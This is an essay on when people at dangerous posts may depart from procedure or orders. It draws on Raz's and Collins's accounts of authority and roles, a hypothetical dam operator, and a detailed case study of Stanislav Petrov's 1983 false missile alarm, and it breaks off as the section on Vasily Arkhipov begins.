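# When to break procedure or disobey orders to prevent a catastrophe

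## Why procedures and orders usually deserve obedience

Armies, missile forces and dangerous industries rely on procedures and orders. A procedure is a rule, checklist or standing order for what a person in a particular post should do in a given situation. Following it is nearly always safer. Occasionally, though, carrying out a procedure or a superior's order threatens mass harm, and the person at the post has to decide whether to depart from it. A departure is any knowing failure to follow a procedure or order. Ethicists and military lawyers have long asked when a departure is permissible, when it is a duty and when it is a mistake. Many of the best-known cases come from the nuclear forces of the Cold War.

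Suppose an operator is working alone at a large dam. Her standing order is to open the spillway gates fully when the reservoir gauge reaches a red mark, which it does at three in the morning. Several hundred people are camping on the flats below for a festival, and the water would reach them twenty minutes after she opened the gates. She calls the chief engineer, but nobody answers. She has worked at the dam for eleven years, and she thinks the wall would hold until morning.

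### What the person at the post cannot see

Her eleven years of experience matter, but there is much she cannot know from the control room. The engineers who set the red mark may have found a weakness in the foundations. The police may have cleared the flats an hour ago. Another dam upstream may already be releasing water because its operator assumes her gates will be open by now.

The philosopher Stephanie Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, traces this kind of ignorance to the way large organisations work. She uses "organisation" only for bodies of more than 150 people, roughly the largest number with whom one person can keep up meaningful contact. In bodies that large, people mostly deal with one another as holders of roles. They also divide the work, so nobody knows in detail what everyone else is doing or can be confident about how best to respond to it. Collins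 concludes that it is often reasonable to trust the system and do one's part, provided one has independent reason to think that the system as a whole behaves decently. This trust can be reasonable even when someone in the organisation is doing wrong. She writes that overriding the presumption of obedience would often be "hubristic".

The engineers also had months to think about floods, while the operator has only minutes, at an hour when few people think well. If she spends those minutes working through the engineers' reasoning again, the gates stay shut, which has the same effect as deciding not to open them.

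The operator upstream also needs to know what she will do, as do the police, who time their evacuations by the red mark. Nobody can plan around an operator who opens the gates only when she agrees with the order, even if her judgement is as good as the engineers'.

The red mark also settles something that engineering cannot settle. A low mark floods the flats more often, and a high one puts more risk on the town further down the valley. Somebody has to choose between those risks. In a democracy that somebody normally answers to a minister, and the minister to voters, whereas the operator answers to nobody in the town. In armed forces the same thought goes by the name of civilian control. Elected leaders decide whether to fight and whom, and officers who act on their own view of the matter, by firing or by holding fire, take the decision away from people whom citizens can vote out. (Whether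 this still binds a soldier whose government has chosen an unjust war is a question on which the philosophers David Estlund and Massimo Renzo disagree.)

### Raz on why an order can bind someone who disagrees with it

The operator therefore has reason to take the order seriously, but it is harder to explain why she should carry it out if she believes it is wrong. The philosophical anarchist Robert Paul Wolff thought she should not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), he argued that every rational person has a duty to act on her own moral assessment on each occasion, and that anyone who complies with a command regardless of its merits breaches that duty.

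The most influential reply comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who in *The Problem of Authority* describes the problem as one of justifying "subjecting one's will to that of another". His solution relies on what he calls an exclusionary reason, which Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, defines in short as a reason not to act for certain reasons. When a friend asks for a favour, the request gives the person asked a new reason to do it, which they may still weigh against the trouble involved. Similarly, the victim of a threat may weigh the threatened harm against the cost of giving in. An order from a legitimate authority gives a soldier both a reason to do the act and a reason to leave his own view of its merits out of the decision, so his objections are excluded rather than outweighed.

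In *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*, the legal philosopher Stephen Perry (1989) recounts Raz's example of a soldier whose orders seem to him unjustified. The soldier ordinarily treats the order as a reason not to act on his own assessment. If he disobeys and his assessment was correct, his superior will feel torn, because the soldier did the right thing on the merits but was wrong to act on his own view of them. Perry also notes that the soldier may go on thinking the order is wrong, since authority rules out only acting on that opinion. This doesn't stop him from voicing it, unless the order also requires silence.

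Raz defends this kind of restriction with the normal justification thesis, which holds that an authority's directives bind a person when treating them as binding is likely to help her comply better with the reasons that already apply to her than trying to follow those reasons directly would. The operator already has reason to keep people from drowning. If following the standing order does this better than relying on her own judgement would, the order binds her for the sake of the people she is worried about.

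Suppose that the standing order gives the right answer (open or keep shut) on 95 nights in 100, that the operator's own judgement does so on 90, and that their errors are independent. Over 1,000 nights, both will be right on 855 and both wrong on 5. Only the order will be right on 95 nights, and only the operator on 45. So when the two conflict, the order is right about two times in three, even though the operator is very good at her job. She errs on 100 nights if she always follows her own judgement and on 50 if she always obeys.

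Obedience still means 50 bad nights, and Raz accepts this. According to Perry, Raz holds that a legitimate authority's directives must sometimes bind even when they are mistaken, because a person who obeys only the correct ones has to go back to relying on her own judgement to identify them.

Under the thesis, an order binds only the people for whom obedience improves matters, and only on the subjects where it does, so Raz doubts that any state has all the authority it claims. He also holds that a person must be able to know that the authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The condition is hard to meet for someone on a night shift who has never seen the engineers' calculations.

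Reliability cannot fully explain authority either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case that Thomas Christiano adapted from Bernard Williams. George, an opponent of the Nazis, agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he knows he will do it worse than anybody else they might appoint. He best serves his own reasons for slowing production by following their instructions. The normal justification thesis then seems to imply that the Nazis have authority over George, which is hard to believe. A natural repair is to limit authority to systems that are at least minimally just. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, also argues that the soundness of its decisions cannot fully explain why a democracy has authority. This fits the point about the red mark, where part of the operator's reason to defer is that the choice between the campers and the town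 belongs to someone else, however well or badly they make it.

### Great mistakes and clear ones

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz distinguishes the size of a mistake from its clarity, which complicates the view that a mistaken order stops binding once the mistake is big enough. His example is the addition of some thirty numbers. If exactly one of them has a decimal fraction and the total comes out as a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, though the error may be tiny. Another total may be off by thousands, and nobody will notice without redoing the sum line by line.

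The difference between great and clear mistakes matters because deferring is meant to save the operator from redoing the engineers' calculation. If orders lapsed whenever they contained a great mistake, she would have to check the engineers' work every night. She can obey without checking, and still stop when something is obviously wrong, if orders lapse only when they are clearly mistaken. At the dam, a red mark set two metres too low because of an error in a flood model is a great mistake but not a clear one. A gauge that reads forty metres behind a thirty-eight-metre wall, on a night when the operator can see dry concrete at the top, is a clear mistake. Suppose the mistake is clear on 20 of the 45 nights when she is right and the order is wrong. If she disobeys on those 20 nights and obeys on all the others, her errors fall from 50 to 30, as long as she does not start seeing clear mistakes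 where there are none.

Raz claimed only that an authority could still do its job if its authority lapsed in the face of clear mistakes, and he took no position on whether it actually does. Perry counts a mistake as clear if it is fairly easy to notice and if one can be fairly certain of it once one has noticed it. Certainty comes in degrees, so there must be some level of confidence at which a person should stop deferring, which Perry calls the epistemic threshold. This threshold can differ from person to person. Someone whose superiors are only a little more reliable than she is, and sometimes erratic, may do best to stop deferring when she is fairly sure that they are wrong, rather than waiting until she is certain. Perry also points out that recognising even a clear mistake takes some knowledge. The operator, for example, can tell that the gauge is faulty only because she knows how high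 the wall is.

Perry defines the threshold by confidence alone, and the amount of harm at stake plays no part in it. That looks wrong at first. When the operator and the order conflict she has about one chance in three of being right, and if opening the gates needlessly would drown hundreds of people, while keeping them shut wrongly would merely damage some machinery, one chance in three is plenty. An argument of this kind is open to her only if the engineers had not already made it. Perry warns that a person who accepts a directive and then weighs the underlying reasons again is counting them twice. If the engineers knew that people camp on the flats and set the mark regardless, because the alternative was to lose the town, the campers' deaths are already in the order. If they set it thirty years ago, when the flats were empty pasture, the campers are news. So a great harm can justify a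 departure, but the operator has to ask what she knows about it that the people who wrote the procedure did not. (Whether enough harm can also suspend an ordinary moral prohibition, as threshold deontologists believe, is a separate matter.)

A quicker way out is to say that the order never covered this situation, since exclusionary reasons have a limited scope. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a manager's instruction may rule out an employee's objection that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. This works well in an office but much less well at a dam or in a missile silo, where the procedure is meant to deal with danger.

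Ehrenberg (2013) distinguishes exceptions built into a procedure from pressing outside concerns that defeat an otherwise authoritative directive. If the standing order reads "open the gates unless this would endanger life immediately downstream", an operator who keeps them shut to protect campers there has followed procedure, though journalists might report that she broke the rules.

Philosophers still argue about whether exclusionary reasons exist. An old complaint is that it cannot be rational to ignore the facts of the case at hand. Raz's main reply was that one watches for clear exceptions and does not reconsider the rest. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons. *Against Deference to Authority* keeps most of Raz's account but replaces them with justified habits of obedience. I doubt these views differ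 much in practice for an operator at a post. Habits and weighty ordinary reasons would also lead the operator to comply on most nights without reopening the question, and would still allow an exception when the gauge reads forty metres.

### Collins on protest as part of the job

Raz treats the limits of obedience as limits on the authority, while Collins looks for them inside the role. Collins thinks that a role comes with several kinds of demands, only some of which come from the boss, and that the usual picture of a whistle-blower as someone who sets her job aside and follows her conscience is therefore often inaccurate.

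A role's fundamental demands follow from the organisation's purpose, which Collins defines as the purpose it could not lose without becoming a different organisation, whatever its leaders currently say they are aiming at. The role's imposed demands are the instructions and expectations that other people place on whoever holds it. Its derived demands are what the fundamental purpose requires in the situation at hand, even if nobody has issued or thought of them. Her example is a legislator, whose fundamental demand is, roughly, to help write laws that reflect the interests or will of constituents. The party whip's instruction to vote a certain way is an imposed demand. If the legislator knows that this instruction is mistaken and goes against the party's manifesto promises, the derived demand is to disobey.

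When imposed and derived demands conflict like this, Collins argues, the holder of a post has an obligation to challenge the imposed ones, and she has that obligation because of her post. The dam exists to control water so that the valley is safe to live in. If opening the gates tonight would plainly defeat that purpose, resisting the standing order is part of the operator's job.

An organisation may have a bad purpose. Collins considers firms that exist only to make a profit. She argues that the profit motive gives employees reason to obey only within a wider system that forbids acts like theft and forgery, so those prohibitions become part of the role. She adds that an organisation capable of attending to moral considerations is bound by them, and passes that constraint on to its members. Some organisations, perhaps including criminal ones, may lack that capacity. Her method fails for these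 organisations, and she doubts that their members have any reason to perform their roles.

A more pressing worry for people in charge of dangerous machinery is that, if the real requirements of a role can differ from everything its holder has been told to do, a holder with strong opinions can redefine the role at will and call the result duty. An officer who wants a war could do this as easily as one who wants to prevent it.

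Collins's account suggests an answer. The role holder cannot choose the organisation's purpose, since it depends on what makes the organisation the one it is. Any demand derived from that purpose must apply it to the facts, and the holder can make mistakes in applying it. The presumption of obedience still holds, as do the reasons for it. A duty to challenge an instruction also often falls well short of permission to defy it. For example, Collins's citizen whose taxes pay for an unjust war must protest against the war, but might not have to withhold the taxes.

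This meets the objection in cases like the legislator's, where anyone can read the manifesto. It is less convincing where people disagree about what the organisation is for, and Collins concedes that an organisation's precise purpose will plausibly be "a highly contestable matter". A missile crew's purpose, for example, could be to deter an attack or to retaliate after one, and both purposes call for the same conduct until deterrence fails. Collins also does not say how sure the operator has to be that tonight's order defeats the purpose of the dam, so her account still needs something like Raz's idea of a clear mistake.

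### The kinds of departure

A departure that is not wrong may be permitted, required or supererogatory. If it is merely permitted, the person does no wrong by departing or by complying. If it is required, compliance would be wrong, as it is in law when an order is manifestly unlawful, meaning that an ordinary person would recognise its illegality at once. A supererogatory departure is morally good but not required, usually because it demands a greater sacrifice than morality can ask of anyone. People tend to call anyone who prevents a disaster a hero, which blurs the difference between required and supererogatory acts. If the operator could keep the gates shut at no risk to herself and clearly ought to, she did her duty by keeping them shut, and a colleague who opened them would deserve blame. If she had to climb down a flooding shaft to jam the mechanism, a colleague who stayed in the control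 room might deserve no blame.

Departures also differ in what the person does. The mildest is objecting, or telling a superior that the order is wrong. This is a departure only if the order demanded silence or instant action, and the superior still makes the decision. Refusing is also open. It leaves the superior with one fewer person to carry out the order, but the superior knows this and can send for someone else. Delaying allows time for better information to arrive. It can be honest ("I am waiting for a second reading") or a disguised refusal. Concealing means withholding or falsifying what one is supposed to report, so that superiors unknowingly make decisions based on false or incomplete information. Intervening means acting to stop other people from carrying out the order, for example by cutting the power to the gates or standing in the way.

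Concealing and intervening need more justification than objecting does, because they leave other people less chance to correct a mistake. An operator who phones the ministry to say that she will not open the gates may be wrong, but the ministry can still send somebody to open them. If she keeps the gates shut and reports that they are open, the ministry won't know to send anyone, and if she is wrong, her mistake will be discovered only when the town floods.

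Judging a real case therefore requires establishing what procedure required, what the person knew at the time, whether they objected, refused, delayed, concealed or intervened, and whether they were obliged to do so or could have complied without doing wrong. Retellings often misstate what procedure required, and the rules may have allowed an act that looks like defiance.

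## Stanislav Petrov and the false missile alarm of 1983

One night in September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated an American missile attack, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false. In the more detailed accounts, he telephoned his superiors about it, and it is unclear whether any order forbade what he did. Specialists disagree about whether a war would have followed if he had got it wrong. Petrov is nevertheless famous as the man who saved the world by disobeying orders. In the usual story, he had orders to pass the warning on but refused, and so the Soviet leadership did not retaliate.

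### Five launches from Montana

Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel and software engineer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which relies mainly on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, he spent most of his time adjusting the programs of the Soviet early-warning system. To keep his knowledge of the system fresh, he also worked regular twelve-hour shifts at its control centre, Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker south of Moscow.

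The satellite part of the system, Oko ("eye"), was new, and the military had formally accepted it only in December 1982. The Soviet Union already had a ring of ground radars, but a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, which left the leadership at most fifteen minutes to decide what to do. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that the Soviets hoped to stretch this to about thirty minutes with satellites that could detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch.

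Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a siren went off and the word "launch" lit up on a large red screen. Petrov told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the alert's reliability "highest", and that he sat for a few seconds unable to move. A minute later the siren sounded for a second launch, then a third, a fourth and a fifth. The alert changed from "launch" to "missile strike". If the computer was right, five intercontinental missiles had left Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The rest of the crew looked at Petrov, and he thought they were close to panic.

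According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. But the operators watching a picture from the satellites' sensors could see no missiles. Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. In one interview he said he called two minutes after the alarm. Twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right, because warheads from a real attack would already have landed.

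Petrov gave several reasons over the years for treating the alarm as false. His briefings had always described an American first strike as massive, and he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. An attack out of the blue seemed unlikely to him even in a tense year. He knew that Oko was unreliable. He was also suspicious of how clear the alert was, since a detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all in those circumstances. The broadcaster RFE/RL quotes him as saying he had "a funny feeling in my gut".

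The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), an Associated Press interview, adds that the ground radars had not confirmed a launch and that Petrov trusted them more than the satellites. This reason is weaker than it seems, because the radars could detect a missile only about halfway through its flight and would have shown nothing for the first quarter of an hour even during a real attack. If he really telephoned after two minutes, he could not yet have learned anything from them.

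### Sunlight on high clouds

The Soviet designers had tried to prevent this kind of error. Oko watched the missile fields at a grazing angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space, whereas American warning satellites looked down on the whole face of the Earth. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that, at Oko's angle, sunlight reflected from clouds would have to cross so much atmosphere on its way to the satellite that it should be too faint to matter.

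Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun could line up with the satellite and the missile fields. Forden and colleagues calculate that the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe, and that a line from it through Malmstrom would have pointed at the sun. They guess that there were high clouds over Montana that day, which would have reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The clouds would have been above most of the air, so little of the light would have been lost. In their account, one cloud after another caught the sun, and the computer counted each as a launch.

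The five launch warnings were therefore the same error repeated five times. An officer who treated each new siren as further confirmation would have become more certain with little new evidence. The 28 or 29 checks probably relied on the same misleading light, so they were not independent confirmation either.

The military set up a high-level commission that answered to the minister of defence. The commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The Soviet Union later placed a warning satellite in a different orbit, above the Atlantic, so that it could always view the American missile fields from two angles.

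Accounts conflict on how the army treated Petrov. Petrov recalled that his commander, Colonel General Yury Votintsev, praised him at first, and said his superiors promised him a reward, which never came. The Associated Press, however, writes that his commanding officer did not support him at the time. Investigators pressed him on why he had not written everything down as it happened, and he received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. Petrov believed they wanted a scapegoat, because rewarding him would have meant blaming the influential people who had designed the system. The army moved him to another post. He retired early and later had a nervous breakdown.

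The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile Russian account, claims that the army discharged Petrov for revealing the incident without permission. This is hard to believe, because Petrov told the BBC that he kept silent for ten years, and it was Votintsev who made the story public in the early 1990s.

### What his orders required

The BBC calls Petrov's decision a breach of his instructions and writes that he chose not to report the launches, but a few paragraphs later it writes that he telephoned headquarters. RFE/RL writes that he had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command and did not. Forden also writes that he refused to pass it on.

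These versions leave out how the alarm travelled. Podvig, who has studied the Soviet warning system for decades, concludes that the computer transmitted it automatically to the command centre above Petrov's, and apparently all the way to the General Staff. Petrov's assessment that the alarm was false then followed the same route. Forden and colleagues had already thought it possible in 2000 that the alarm had gone beyond Petrov's centre, because he remembered taking calls from people who wanted more information. An undated list, *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, says the alarm did not reach the command points that a real warning would have reached, but it gives no source, whereas Podvig's account draws on interviews and the memoirs of the officers involved.

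If the alarm had already reached his superiors, Petrov could not have withheld it and could only add his opinion. He also did not conceal anything, since he told headquarters about the alarm and said he thought it was false.

It is less clear whether Petrov was entitled to give an opinion. According to Forden and colleagues, his centre's task was to validate satellite warnings before the main warning centre received them as genuine, and Russia Matters agrees that the judgement fell to him as the officer in command. If so, he followed procedure. The PIR Center, relying on a retired general, Vasily Lata, says that Petrov's duties did not include analysing the situation, and that he had only to report the alarm, which the main centre would then compare with data from other sources. If Lata is right, Petrov went slightly beyond his role by interpreting the alarm as well as reporting it, but he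 withheld nothing from the people whose job was to interpret it.

The BBC's version of the rule lies between these and is the most interesting for the question of obedience. The duty officer made the decision, but he had to base it on the computer's readings, and the operators who watched the picture were only a support service. This rule has the structure that Raz described, since it gives the officer a decision but excludes some of the reasons he might otherwise use to make it. The PIR Center accuses Petrov of inconsistency because he sometimes said that he could not use the operators' information and sometimes that it had helped him to decide. Both statements could be true if he relied on evidence that the rule required him to ignore. In that case he did depart from procedure, though nobody at headquarters could have known it from his call.

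Such a departure would be hard to defend as a response to a clear mistake, because Petrov was not certain that there was one. A better defense would be that he knew something the rule did not allow for. A rule that binds an officer to the computer makes sense if the computer is reliable, but Petrov, who worked on its programs, knew that the army had put it into service before it was ready. Such a rule would also have required what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence.

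Petrov told the BBC, "That was my job", and there is a good argument that he was right. If a computer already sends its alarms up the chain of command, an officer who merely repeats them adds nothing, so the army had a reason to keep a man at that desk only if it wanted his judgement. Collins's account of roles also supports this view. A warning centre exists to tell the leadership whether missiles are coming, and an officer who confirmed an alarm he believed to be false would have defeated that purpose, however closely he followed his instructions.

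He also said that the army was lucky he was on shift. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he thought that his colleagues, whom the army had taught to give and obey orders, would have reported an attack. Nobody can check this, but Podvig finds that operators generally regarded the warning system as unreliable and tended to interpret its alarms accordingly, so another officer might well have reached the same conclusion.

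### How likely an attack was

Petrov had to judge how likely it was that the display in front of him came from a real attack. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the answer if one knows how likely an attack was before the siren went off and how often such a display would appear with and without an attack:

chance of attack given the display = (prior chance of attack × chance of the display if attacked) ÷ (overall chance of the display)

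The overall chance of the display appearing on a given night is the chance that an attack causes it plus the chance that something else does. Nobody knows the true figures for 1983, so the ones that follow are illustrative.

Suppose the chance of an American attack on any such night was 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the screen had a 5% chance of showing five missiles during an attack, since a first strike would nearly always involve far more, and that a fault had a 0.1% chance of producing the same display on a night without an attack. Out of ten million such nights, there would be an attack on 1,000, and the screen would show five missiles on 50 of those. It would also show five missiles on 9,999 of the 9,999,000 nights without an attack. So the display would appear on 10,049 nights and be genuine on 50 of them, or about 0.5%.

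An attack is fifty times as likely after the alarm as it was before, but still very unlikely because the initial probability was so low.

A display of a massive strike would be stronger evidence of an attack than a display of five missiles. Suppose it would appear on 90% of the nights with an attack and on only 0.001% of the others. In ten million nights with 1,000 attacks, it would appear 900 times because of an attack and about 100 times because of a fault, so it would have a 90% chance of being genuine. This supports Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles. Forden thinks that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of launches on the screen instead of five, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake.

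The 90% figure depends on false displays of a massive attack being extremely rare, and there are reasons to doubt that they were. In November 1979, somebody loaded a realistic training tape into the American warning system's computer, and three command posts saw a full Soviet attack on their screens. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar station ran a simulated Chinese attack without telling his superiors, during a visit by a senior party official, and the alarm reached the General Staff. If a false display of a massive strike appeared once every ten years, the chance that such a display was genuine would drop from 90% to about 25%.

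The figure for five missiles also depends on its assumptions. The superpowers feared decapitation, a small strike that would kill a country's leaders before they could respond, and five missiles might be enough for that. But even if half of all attacks would have looked like this, the chance of attack rises only to about 5%. Raising the prior makes more difference. In a crisis so bad that the chance of an attack on a given night was 1 in 100, the probability of a real attack, given the same five missiles, would be about one in three.

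Petrov's own estimate was far higher than 0.5%. He told the BBC and the Associated Press that he had thought the odds were 50/50. Given the other figures in the example, he would have had to put the chance of an attack that night at about 2% before the siren sounded. He may have meant only that he did not know. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and even odds are hard to reconcile with his belief that nobody starts a war with five missiles. Still, he had only minutes to think, and his screen gave the alert its highest reliability rating. That rating presumably described how closely the signal resembled a launch, and could not reflect how unlikely a launch was in the first place.

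### When to report a doubtful alarm

An officer who knows the chance of an attack still has to decide what to report. Let p be that chance, given everything he has seen. If he calls the alarm false, this does harm only if the attack is real and the delay makes a difference. Let r be the chance that it does and W the harm of withholding a true warning, so that the expected harm is p × r × W. If he reports an attack, this does harm only if there is none and the checks further up the chain also fail. Let q be the chance that they fail and F the harm of a false warning that nobody catches, so that the expected harm is (1 − p) × q × F. He should therefore report an attack when

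p × r × W > (1 − p) × q × F

With p at 0.5% and r equal to q, Petrov should report an attack only if withholding a true warning would be at least about 200 times as harmful as giving a false one. That is implausible, because in a real attack the missiles are already in flight and no warning can stop them, though it might help the leadership survive and retaliate. A false warning could start a war that would not otherwise have happened.

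If Petrov really thought the odds were even, the probabilities of a real attack and a false alarm cancel out, and the decision depends on what his superiors would do with his report. He told the BBC that if he had confirmed the attack, nobody would have said a word against it. An officer who believes this, and who thinks a mistaken nuclear war is worse than a late warning, should call a 50/50 alarm false, but one who trusts the checks above him should report it. For example, suppose that delaying a true warning matters in one case in ten, that later checks miss a false warning in one case in a thousand, and that a false warning that gets through is ten times as harmful as a withheld true one. Withholding the alarm then does ten times the expected harm of reporting it.

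It is risky to rely on later checks, because the people who carry them out may be relying on the officer. If three command centres each let one false alarm in ten through, and their errors are independent, only one in a thousand gets past them all. But if they are all looking at the same satellite data, and each assumes that the centre below has done its work, the figure may be close to one in ten. (Rules that require several people to agree, like the one on Vasily Arkhipov's submarine, face the same difficulty.)

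The rule can also require the officer to call an alarm false when he is nearly sure that it is real. This happens if the screen shows a massive strike, p is 90%, r and q are equal, and he again considers a false warning ten times as harmful as a withheld true one. A state whose warning officers reasoned like this would in effect have no warning system, and an enemy who found out might be tempted to attack. The leadership should decide how to weigh a late response against a mistaken one, just as the dam's operator should not set the height of the red mark. The officer can contribute his estimate of p, and he serves his superiors best by telling them what the screen shows, what it fails to show and how much he trusts it.

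It is uncertain whether Petrov kept to this. WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) quotes him as saying, "I told myself I won't be the cause of World War III". If that was his reason, he was weighing the harms himself, and might have called the alarm false even if he had thought it was probably real. But he told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about who would start a war and had to decide how reliable the computer was. In that case he was only estimating p, though he still told headquarters that the alarm was false when he could honestly say only that he doubted it. The interviews took place decades after the event, and they don't establish which memory is more accurate.

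### Whether a war would have followed

Whether Petrov prevented a war depends mainly on q, the chance that everyone above him would have failed to notice the mistake.

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a leading expert on nuclear command, thought the danger was high. In *Mad Fiction*, Blair (2014) argues that neither superpower could safely wait for an attack to land, since a few warheads could kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces. The Soviets therefore copied the American policy of launch on warning, firing after the warning system detects an attack but before the warheads arrive. He adds that both sides doubted even this would work and leaned towards striking first in a crisis.

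He considered the autumn of 1983 especially dangerous. In an interview quoted in Bright Star Sound's *Skepticism*, a page on a website that honours Petrov, he described the Soviet Union as a system "geared to expect an attack" and to retaliate very quickly. Three weeks before the alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, had set up a worldwide intelligence operation in 1981, while he was head of the KGB, to look for signs of an American surprise attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, said he never met a colleague who believed in such an attack, but they all reported signs of one because they had orders to. This obedience distorted the leadership's view of the world, and Petrov's superiors would have interpreted a confirmed alarm in light of that view.

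Podvig thinks the danger is "somewhat exaggerated". He argues that the Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, planning instead to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. In peacetime its missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would assess any alarm. The General Staff would then have to arrange a conference call with the political and military leaders, who at that point could only issue a preliminary command that made it possible to transmit a launch order later. They would normally wait until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil before giving the order itself. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to fire while an attack was still under way, but this plan also relied on detecting explosions first.

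Earlier mistakes offer some support. Neither the simulated Chinese attack of 1978 nor another false alarm in March 1979 started the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Standard procedure was to obey it, but only one centre did. The others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it.

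Russian officials have also denied that Petrov averted a war. When he received an award at the United Nations in New York in 2006, Russia's mission there said in a statement reproduced by RFE/RL that neither superpower would even consider using nuclear weapons "on the basis of data from a single source or a system". The mission said this would require confirmation from radars, satellites, intelligence reports and so on. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation.

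The Russian mission had an obvious interest in making the Soviet system look safe, and these accounts differ somewhat on what the leadership would wait for before launching. A leadership that waits for radar confirmation can still fire before any warhead lands, which is a form of launch on warning, whereas Podvig describes one that waits for explosions. The difference hardly matters here, because sunlight on clouds over Montana could produce neither a radar track nor an explosion. Even Blair describes the Soviet policy as drawing on both satellites and ground radars. For a war to follow, Andropov and his generals would have had to act on the satellites alone, against their usual practice, or disbelieve radars that showed nothing.

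That makes Podvig's conclusion the more likely one, though he admits that there is almost no documentary record of Soviet nuclear accidents and that the system was technically capable of launch on warning. A written procedure is also poor evidence of what frightened men would do with fifteen minutes left. So q was probably small, but we can't say that it was zero.

People who argue about Petrov tend to overlook that the dispute also affects r. If Blair is right, a false alarm and a delay were both very dangerous, because a leadership that cannot survive the first warheads needs every minute of warning. If Podvig is right, both were much less dangerous. The chances of harm from a false alarm and from a delay therefore rise and fall together, and the decision rule depends on their ratio. At a 0.5% chance of attack, Petrov's report was the right one on either account, unless later checks were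 so good that a false warning was practically harmless.

### What he deserves praise for

Petrov deserves praise for reducing even a small risk of nuclear war, although we would need the Soviet archives to know whether he prevented one. Russia Matters cites an estimate that a nuclear war between the superpowers could have killed about a hundred million people on the first day. If confirming the alarm would have raised the chance of war by just one in a thousand, reporting it as false saved 100,000 lives on average, in the way that a vaccine saves lives by reducing risk.

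People can also judge him by what he knew. He did not know whether his superiors would catch a mistake, and he believed that they would not. With the siren going and his crew close to panic, he told headquarters that the computer was wrong, when agreeing with it would have been safer for him. This took courage whether or not there were good checks above him. It would have taken the same courage if the missiles had been real, although the world, or what remained of it, would have remembered him very differently. (Philosophers call this problem moral luck.)

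Petrov can be praised for courage even if he broke no rule and did no more than his duty. If assessing alarms was part of his post, he had a duty to say what he thought of this one, and he did so openly and early enough for others to overrule him. A colleague who confirmed the alarm while thinking it false would have failed in that duty, but one who confirmed it because he sincerely believed the computer would have made an honest mistake. Much of the blame for that mistake would belong to the people who had put an unfinished system into service and trained its officers to trust it.

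## Vasily Arkhipov and the nuclear torpedo of 1962

There is good evidence for parts of the popular story about Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, but very little for its account of a vote among three officers. In the story, all three had to agree before the submarine B-59 could fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. The other two wanted to fire, and Arkhipov saved the world by refusing. Such a veto would have given him more power than Petrov, who could tell his superiors that an alarm was false but could not stop them from acting on it.

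### The hunt for B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba on 1 October 1962. Each carried 22 torpedoes, including one with a nuclear warhead that the Americans did not know about. Sherwin's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* puts the warhead's power at 15 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb. Valentin Savitsky commanded one of the submarines, B-59, and Arkhipov sailed with him as the brigade's chief of staff. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, and American ships and aircraft began hunting the submarines.

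A diesel submarine has to come up regularly to run its engines and recharge its batteries, but the US forces hunting B-59 kept it submerged. In a 1997 speech, published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov recalled temperatures of 50°C in the compartments and over 60°C in the hottest, too little drinking water, and several times the normal level of carbon dioxide. Men fainted, recovered and went back on watch.

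Under US Navy procedure, ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges to signal an unidentified submarine to surface heading east. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that collects declassified documents, the State Department sent this procedure to the Soviet foreign ministry, but the submarine commanders said they never received it. Peace News writes that B-59 did receive it before diving on 25 October. Even a crew that knew the signal might have mistaken it for an attack, because a practice charge beside the hull is very loud. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team on B-59, compared the experience to sitting in a metal barrel being hit with a sledgehammer.

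The submarine also had no contact with Moscow. The officers had heard only snatches of American radio broadcasts about the crisis and knew just that the situation was tense. When the charges went off on 27 October, they could reasonably wonder whether war had begun.

### What the witnesses remembered

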